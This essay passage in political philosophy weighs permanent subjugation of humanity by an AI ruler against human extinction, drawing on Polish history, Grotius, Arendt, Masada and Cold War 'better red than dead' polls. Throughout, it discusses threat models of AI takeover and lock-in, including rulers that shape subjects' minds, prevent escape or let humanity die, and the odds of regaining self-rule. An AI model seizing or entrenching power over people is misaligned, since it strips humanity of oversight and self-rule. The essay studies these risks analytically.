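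Competition among AI systems may be humanity's best hope of regaining self-rule. A reader of Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* asked whether lock-in would hold if several AI institutions had conflicting values. Poland's history gives some grounds for optimism, since the three powers that ruled it eventually brought one another down. But they cooperated against the Poles for more than a century, and began bidding for Polish support only when they needed soldiers. Rival AI systems might have nothing to gain from human support. MacAskill adds that they could sign treaties that their own machines would enforce, or reach a balance in which defence was so much easier than attack that no one ever lost territory.

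A power outside the AI's control could also emerge. If the AI spread to other stars, messages between it and its colonies would take years, and distant governments have often drifted apart. But the methods that keep one AI loyal to its original goals could also keep its colonies loyal, and even a rebellious colony might not care about people on Earth.

### How the chance of recovery adds up

Suppose humanity has a constant 1 per cent chance of regaining self-rule in each generation. The chance that 300 generations all fail is 0.99^300, or about 5 per cent. Humanity would therefore have about a 95 per cent chance of regaining self-rule within 7,500 years, counting 25 years to a generation.

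If the first generation instead has a 10 per cent chance of regaining self-rule, but the chance halves with each generation as the ruler becomes more secure, humanity's chance of ever recovering is only about 19 per cent. Nearly all of that falls in the first four generations. A steady 1 per cent chance per generation gives a higher total chance after 21 generations.

A third possibility, between these two, is that the chance starts at 10 per cent and falls more slowly, to half that in the second generation, a third of it in the third, a quarter in the fourth and so on.

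| Generations under the ruler | Steady 1% | 10%, halving each time | 10%, then a half, a third, a quarter of that ... |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 10% | 10% |
| 10 | 10% | 19% | 26% |
| 100 | 63% | 19% | 41% |
| 300 | 95% | 19% | 47% |
| Without limit | Certain | 19% | Certain |

How the chance changes from one generation to the next therefore matters more in the long run than where it starts. Recovery is eventually certain only if the chances for all the generations add up to infinity. They do in the first and third cases, but in the second they add up to only 20 per cent.

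Plato's claim that everything possible will happen in infinite time is therefore false if the ruler tightens its control fast enough. Even where the claim holds, it may not help anyone. In the third case, humanity would need about five trillion generations to reach a 95 per cent chance of freedom, which is far longer than the sun will last.

Escape velocity resembles the second case, or something worse. If a ruler's risk of losing power halves with each term while the term doubles in length, the risk per year falls to a quarter each time. Human dictators also often become more secure over time, but the chance of change rises again when they die and someone must replace them. An AI that never needed a successor would give its subjects no such opportunity. But nobody has measured any of these chances for AI, and the halving is only an illustration. If a ruler's control weakened with age, through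 accumulated errors or changes of purpose, the chance of recovery would rise over time and freedom would come sooner than in any of these three cases.

### Freedom as a gift

The ruler might also decide to free the subjects without their doing anything. Grotius discusses a similar case, in which Philip of Macedon took the island of Halonesus from pirates who had stolen it from Athens. Philip was willing to hand it over, but the Athenians wanted this called "restoring" the island rather than "giving" it. Grotius thought they had a point, because pirates acquire no title to what they steal, so the island had been Athenian all along.

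Lithuania insisted on the same distinction in 1990, when it declared that it was restoring its independence. Moscow responded with a law that allowed a Soviet republic to secede only after a two-thirds majority in a referendum and a transition of up to five years. Lithuania refused to use the law because asking permission to secede would have meant admitting that it had belonged to the union.

By this reasoning, an AI that had wrongfully seized power would be returning what already belonged to humanity, whatever the AI called it. If people had freely put the AI in charge, with no right to take the power back, its departure would look more like a gift. People would regain the self-rule they wanted in either case.

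Whether the ruler could take back the freedom it grants matters more. An AI that let people elect parliaments but could dissolve them in an afternoon would not count as expelled under Grotius's test, because it would still have free and open access to everything. Its subjects would be better off than before, but they would be like Pettit's horse on a loose rein and would not have recovered self-rule. They would have recovered it if the ruler dismantled its armies, gave them control of their own defences, and could not rebuild its power faster than they could respond. It should not matter that they did nothing to bring this about, just as a prisoner is free when the jailer unlocks the door and leaves, even if she never tried to escape.

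A kind ruler might worry that people would soon misuse their freedom or fall under a new tyrant, and might leave a guardian AI behind to prevent it. If people could dismiss the guardian, they would be fully self-governing but at risk. Otherwise, they would still live under a power they had not chosen and could not remove, although its only job would be to stop anyone else from taking over. Many people would accept that arrangement, which would be closer to self-rule than any other form of AI custody but would still fall short of it.

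### People rebuilt from stored genomes

If recovery can come as a gift, extinction might not be quite final either. An AI that had let everyone die could later grow new human beings from stored genetic data and let them govern the Earth as they liked.

In Grotius's view, they would be a new people, as the later Thebans were. They could claim self-rule in their own right, as any people can, but would not inherit the claim of those who had died.

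Whether the species itself had survived may depend on how the AI made the new humans. A child born from an embryo that a couple froze before they died is still their child. If the AI used stored embryos, or copied the genomes of particular people, the new humans would arguably be descendants of the old ones, and the death of everyone alive would not have been extinction in the full sense. If it designed new genomes from statistical records, their link to the old humans would be much weaker. Sienicki and Sienicki allow for successors that carry on humanity's prospects, but point out that anyone who counts them must first define what continuity requires. It might mean shared genes, an unbroken line of parents and children, or an unbroken culture, and the answer here differs with each.

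If another species built a civilisation in our place, that would not count as humanity recovering, even if the species lived well and did great things. In the Forethought essay, MacAskill thinks this more likely than not to happen on Earth if human beings died out but most other mammals survived, since the planet will stay habitable for hundreds of millions of years.

If humanity could be rebuilt after extinction, extinction would not be sure to be permanent, which narrows one difference between it and subjugation. An AI with total power and complete records could reverse either one whenever it chose. But subjugated people could also be freed by the AI's mistakes, its rivals or their own efforts, whereas the dead could return only if someone decided to bring them back.

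### What would settle the question

People could never be certain that their subjugation was permanent, but if it lasted long enough, they would have evidence that it was. Suppose they began by thinking it equally likely that their chance of freedom was a steady 1 per cent per generation or that it started at 10 per cent and halved each generation. After 300 generations without freedom, they should be about 94 per cent confident that it was halving, because with a steady chance they would probably have been free by then.

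Sienicki and Sienicki ask instead for an explanation of why every realistic way for humanity to regain self-rule would stay closed. Researchers could gather some of this evidence before any takeover. They can test whether AI systems keep the same goals through copying, retraining and years of use, and whether one system can reliably detect a change in another. If goals drift however carefully a system checks itself, an AI ruler's control would probably weaken over time. The case for permanent control becomes much stronger if the checks work almost perfectly.

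The other evidence concerns the limits of the ruler's power. It would matter whether the ruler had rivals that could gain by helping people, whether people still controlled something it needed, such as the factories that made its chips, and whether it left their children's minds alone. A humanity with some of these advantages would be in a position more like Poland's after 1795 than like the one Jaspers feared. One workable way back to self-rule would be enough to show that its subjugation was not permanent.

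## Whether anyone may choose between the two for humanity

A victim usually hands over his wallet when a robber threatens to shoot him. His choice is good evidence that losing a wallet is less bad than dying, but it gives the robber no right to the money. Similarly, if humanity would accept permanent subjugation to avoid extinction, or extinction to avoid permanent subjugation, that would be some evidence of which wrongs it more.

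People's choices are only indirect evidence of which wrong is deeper, because people choose between outcomes, and the worse outcome isn't always the deeper wrong. People also choose on their own behalf. An islander who prefers the administrator to the poisoned wells may just want to live, and may not care whether the islanders survive as a people.

### Arendt on choosing for the human race

The February 1958 *Worldview* editorial "To the Summit—Reluctantly" reports Hannah Arendt's view that thermonuclear weapons had made the old choice between liberty and death implausible. A man may make that choice for himself, but "he cannot choose between them for the whole human race."

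Arendt (1962) argues in her contribution to *The Cold War and the West* that people who say "better dead than red" forget that risking one's own life for the freedom of one's country and of posterity is very different from risking the existence of the species. A soldier's death can help secure freedom for later generations only if those generations exist.

Arendt adds that the slogan goes back to antiquity and rests on the belief that slaves are not human because people lose their human nature when they lose their freedom. If that were true, a slave would have little left to lose by dying. She thought nobody still believed it, least of all the liberals who were repeating the slogan. This is a reason to doubt Jaspers's premise that life under total rule is not truly human.

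Arendt did not favour "better red than dead" either. In *On Revolution* (1963), she accuses both sides of bad faith. Those who say they prefer death privately expect civilisation to survive the war, while those who say they prefer Communist rule privately expect that slavery will not be so bad and freedom will not vanish forever. If she is right, hardly anyone in the debate was choosing between extinction and permanent subjugation.

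Worldview returned to the subject in May 1958 and added that a man may choose death only "for the sake of life for others". That seems too strict, since few people would condemn a prisoner who killed himself to escape torture. But it rules out choosing death for the whole species, as Schell later argued.

Russell denied that any country may exterminate neutral peoples to defend its own form of government. He thought those peoples' right of self-preservation entitled them to try to prevent a nuclear war, and he asked whether democracy did not require their consent before anyone involved them in one. Both the United States and the Soviet Union had said they would fight a nuclear war over Berlin rather than accept a settlement they disliked. In 1961 the two countries together had about 400 million inhabitants, roughly one-eighth of the world's population. People in countries that build no advanced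 AI could likewise complain that a race to superintelligence involves them without their consent.

*Red or Dead?*, a 1963 editorial in the Canadian Journal of Theology, questions whether choosing death is the braver course. A man who rushes to his death in a ruined world may have less courage than one who goes on working and bearing witness through poverty and oppression.

The objection about consent also counts against surrender. A government that handed the world to a permanent tyrant would decide the fate of Indians, Africans and the unborn without their consent, just as a government that destroyed the world would.

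Subjugation still leaves more choice to those who disagree with the decision than extinction does. Under most rulers, people who would rather die than submit can die, and a later generation could agree to have no more children. After extinction, nobody who would have preferred life under the ruler can have it. The difference would disappear only if the ruler prevented suicide and forced people to reproduce, which an AI with enough control might be able to do. So anyone who had to decide for everyone without asking would have a good reason to choose subjugation, unless it was likely to be unbearable. But this is a reason for caution when people disagree, and it would hold even if the two wrongs were equally deep.

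### Saguntum and Masada

Ancient writers describe several communities that chose to die together rather than submit. In 219 BC Hannibal besieged Saguntum, a Spanish city allied with Rome, for about eight months. According to Livy, he offered to spare the inhabitants if they gave up their gold and silver, left unarmed with two garments each, and settled where he told them. Leading citizens threw their treasure into a fire instead, and many of them jumped in after it. When the city fell, some of the men burned their houses down with themselves and their families inside. The Roman poet Silius Italicus later retold the story as a mass suicide by almost the whole people.

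The Greek historian Polybius, who wrote more than a century before Livy, does not mention a mass suicide. He reports that Hannibal shared out the prisoners among his soldiers. Livy mentions captives too, and many Saguntines must have survived, since they later got their city back.

The story of Masada comes from the Jewish historian Josephus. In AD 73 or 74, Jewish rebels held Masada, a fortress above the Dead Sea, and a Roman army was about to capture it. The rebels' leader, Eleazar ben Yair, urged them to die free. The men killed their wives and children, ten men chosen by lot killed the other men, and one of the ten killed the other nine and then himself. Josephus puts the dead at 960. Two women and five children survived by hiding underground.

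No other ancient author describes the suicide. Josephus was not there, and ancient historians routinely composed the speeches they attributed to people. Archaeologists who excavated the site in the 1960s found the remains of fewer than thirty people, and scholars dispute whether these were the rebels. In 1982 the historian Shaye Cohen concluded that some of the defenders probably killed themselves and their families, but that others fought on or tried to hide, and that Josephus had turned this into a unanimous act. The archaeologist Jodi Magness, who has excavated the Roman siege works, thinks archaeology cannot show whether the mass suicide happened.

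Even if both stories were accurate, they would have little bearing on mild rule. The defenders of Masada expected the Romans to kill or enslave them, and most Jews lived elsewhere and would survive them. Not everyone there chose to die. Children cannot agree to a suicide pact, and the two women who hid evidently wanted to live. Arendt's objection to choosing for the human race therefore applies even to a fortress of fewer than a thousand people.

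Most conquered peoples went on living and having children, as the Poles did after 1795. Their behaviour is better evidence than a few famous sieges, because it covers many millions of people over centuries. But parents rarely have children to keep a people in existence, and most conquered people could hope that foreign rule would end.

### What the Cold War polls measured

During the Berlin crisis of 1958–61, when the Soviet Union was pressing the Western powers to leave the city, Gallup's British organisation asked people, "Would you rather be Red than dead?" According to Time, which called the question loaded, 31 per cent chose Red, 21 per cent preferred nuclear war to Communist subjugation, and 48 per cent refused to answer. About 60 per cent of those who answered chose Communist rule, but the people who refused could easily have reversed the result. Only one person in eight thought Berlin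 was worth a nuclear war, so some of those who preferred war to subjugation apparently did not want one over Berlin.

Americans seem to have answered very differently. In a poll from the 1961 crisis, 82 per cent preferred nuclear war to communism, according to *Better Dead Than Red*, a page on a website about Cold War civil defence. The page does not name the pollster or quote the question, so the figure is uncertain. If it is roughly right, it contradicts a contributor to *The Cold War and the West* who thought it obvious that the ordinary man, given a free choice, would prefer a harsh life under Communism to death in a nuclear war.

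Part of the explanation may be that Americans were more hopeful of surviving. Only 3 per cent of the British thought they had a good chance of living through an all-out nuclear war. Gallup asked Americans about their own chances several months after the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. Five per cent called them very good, 37 per cent 50-50, and 52 per cent poor. The two questions are not strictly comparable, but about two Americans in five thought they had at least an even chance. For them, choosing war did not mean choosing their own death, let alone the end of humanity. Some intellectuals took a similar view, including a contributor to *The Cold War and the West* who denied that nuclear war would probably destroy mankind.

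Fear of disapproval may also have affected the answers. The Canadian politician Lester Pearson once said that Communist domination might conceivably be a lesser evil than total destruction. According to the Canadian Journal of Theology, opponents used the remark in an election campaign to call him soft on Communism, and most politicians then avoided the subject. Americans interviewed in 1961 might have been just as careful.

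A later survey, reported in Voorhoeve's *Pacifist-Neutralism in Western Europe*, offered ways of avoiding both outcomes. It asked people in March 1981 how their country could best provide for its security, and the options included keeping NATO as it was, changing it, and setting up a separate European force. Greater accommodation to Soviet interests was chosen by 2 per cent of Norwegians, 3 per cent of the British, 6 per cent of West Germans and of the Dutch, and 7 per cent of the French. Few people chose accommodation when they had alternatives, but it fell far short of Soviet rule, and the survey did not ask them to compare either with death.

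In a widely cited 2023 survey, the research group AI Impacts asked AI researchers for the probability that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5 per cent. The question combines the two outcomes and treats them as comparably bad. It measures how likely researchers think they are, not which one people would prefer.

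### Risking extinction and preferring it

Someone who would risk extinction to escape subjugation may still think extinction is worse. Suppose she values a free future for humanity at 1, extinction at 0 and permanent subjugation at *v*. Suppose also that she can avoid certain subjugation only by taking a gamble that leads to extinction with probability *p* and freedom otherwise. The gamble's expected value is 1 − *p*, so she should take it whenever *p* is less than 1 − *v*.

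If *v* is 0.7, she should accept any risk of extinction below 30 per cent, even though she thinks extinction is much worse than subjugation. She would think subjugation worse only if *v* were negative, and she would then accept even certain extinction. The Americans who preferred nuclear war may therefore have agreed with the British about which outcome was worse, and disagreed only about how likely war was to end in disaster. Jaspers's willingness to stake all life for freedom is open to the same interpretation.

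In *The Cold War and the West*, Dennis Wrong wrote that the problem for governments was how to balance the risk of nuclear war against the risk of Communist expansion, since giving priority to the first did not remove the second. This calculation assumes that people should weigh humanity's survival as they would any other gamble. Someone who thinks nobody may gamble with the species would refuse even a 1 per cent risk of extinction, however bad she thought subjugation was.

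### People who already live under a ruler

Another contributor to *The Cold War and the West* thought it pointless to choose in advance between nuclear war and surrender while there were still ways to avoid both. This is sensible political advice. It also suggests a reason to distrust the polls, since people are often bad at predicting how they would feel about a life they have never led. For example, people with serious disabilities generally rate their lives much higher than healthy people expect. Subjects of a kind AI ruler might likewise find their lives better than free people had imagined.

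Their answers could mislead in a different way, because people often stop wanting what they cannot have. The philosopher Jon Elster called this an *adaptive preference* and compared it to the fable of the fox who decides that the grapes he cannot reach are sour. The economist Amartya Sen gave an example from Singur, near Calcutta, where researchers surveyed people's health in 1944, the year after a great famine. Nearly half of the widowers described their health as poor or indifferent, but only 2.5 per cent of the widows did. Sen thought the widows complained less because they had much less than the men and had learned to expect less, not because they were healthier.

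People do not always adapt to very harsh rule. In January 1856 Margaret Garner, who had escaped from slavery in Kentucky, killed her two-year-old daughter in Ohio rather than let slave catchers take the child back. She knew slavery firsthand and judged it worse than death. But most enslaved parents raised their children, and Garner, like the fathers at Masada, made the choice for someone too young to make it.

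Preferences can also change quickly once people have a realistic alternative. In March 1991 about 70 per cent of voters in Ukraine supported keeping the Soviet Union as a reformed federation. In December, after the failed coup in Moscow, more than 90 per cent voted for independence. Many may have wanted independence all along but thought it hopeless or dangerous, while others probably changed their minds. Either way, the March vote was a poor guide to what Ukrainians would choose once independence was possible.

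None of them was choosing between Soviet rule and death. But the votes suggest that the subjects of an AI ruler could show what they thought of its rule only if they had a real chance to end it. Even a free vote might show little more than the ruler's success in shaping their wishes if it had done so since their childhood.

### People who are not yet born

Future generations would bear most of the consequences of either outcome, and nobody can ask them. Wales has had a Future Generations Commissioner since 2016 to speak up for their interests, but the commissioner has to guess what they would say.

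Waiting and asking people afterwards would not solve the problem, because only subjugation would leave anyone to answer. If the hundredth generation under the ruler said they were glad to be alive, that would be good evidence that their lives were worth living, but it would not show that subjugation had wronged humanity less than extinction would have. The child in Kavka's example, whose parents conceived it in order to sell it into slavery, might also be glad to be alive and still have a very serious complaint.

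### What a fair test would need

A better survey would make both outcomes permanent, with no escape from the ruler and no survivors of the catastrophe. It would also describe life under the ruler, because people might accept an administrator who built hospitals but choose death over endless torture.

A survey on this question would have to separate people's fear of their own deaths from their concern for humanity. It would do this better by asking them to compare universal sterilisation with permanent rule by a kind AI than by asking about a massacre. Respondents should say which they would choose and, separately, which would wrong humanity more, since the two answers may differ.

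Participants would have to come from every part of the world, including countries with no say in the development of AI. One vote per person would give India and China together more than a third of the votes, while an equal vote for each people would give Tuvalu, with about ten thousand inhabitants, as much weight as India. The first method suits the view that humanity is simply all its members, and the second the view that it governs itself through its many peoples. A result that held under both methods would be much more convincing than one that held under only one.

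People would also need time to hear arguments and change their minds, perhaps in a citizens' assembly like the one Ireland convened in 2016, in which 99 people considered abortion and other questions. The group should include people who have lived under foreign rule or a dictatorship. The organisers could then ask each person what risk of extinction they would accept to avoid permanent subjugation. The answers would show which outcome each person thought worse, and by how much.

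Even a very large majority would have no right to impose its choice. If nine people in ten preferred extinction, they would not be entitled to kill the tenth, and if nine in ten accepted an AI ruler, the tenth would still live under a power she had not chosen. A poll would be evidence of what people value, and it would be most reliable if the organisers ran it before any AI system was powerful enough to influence the answers.
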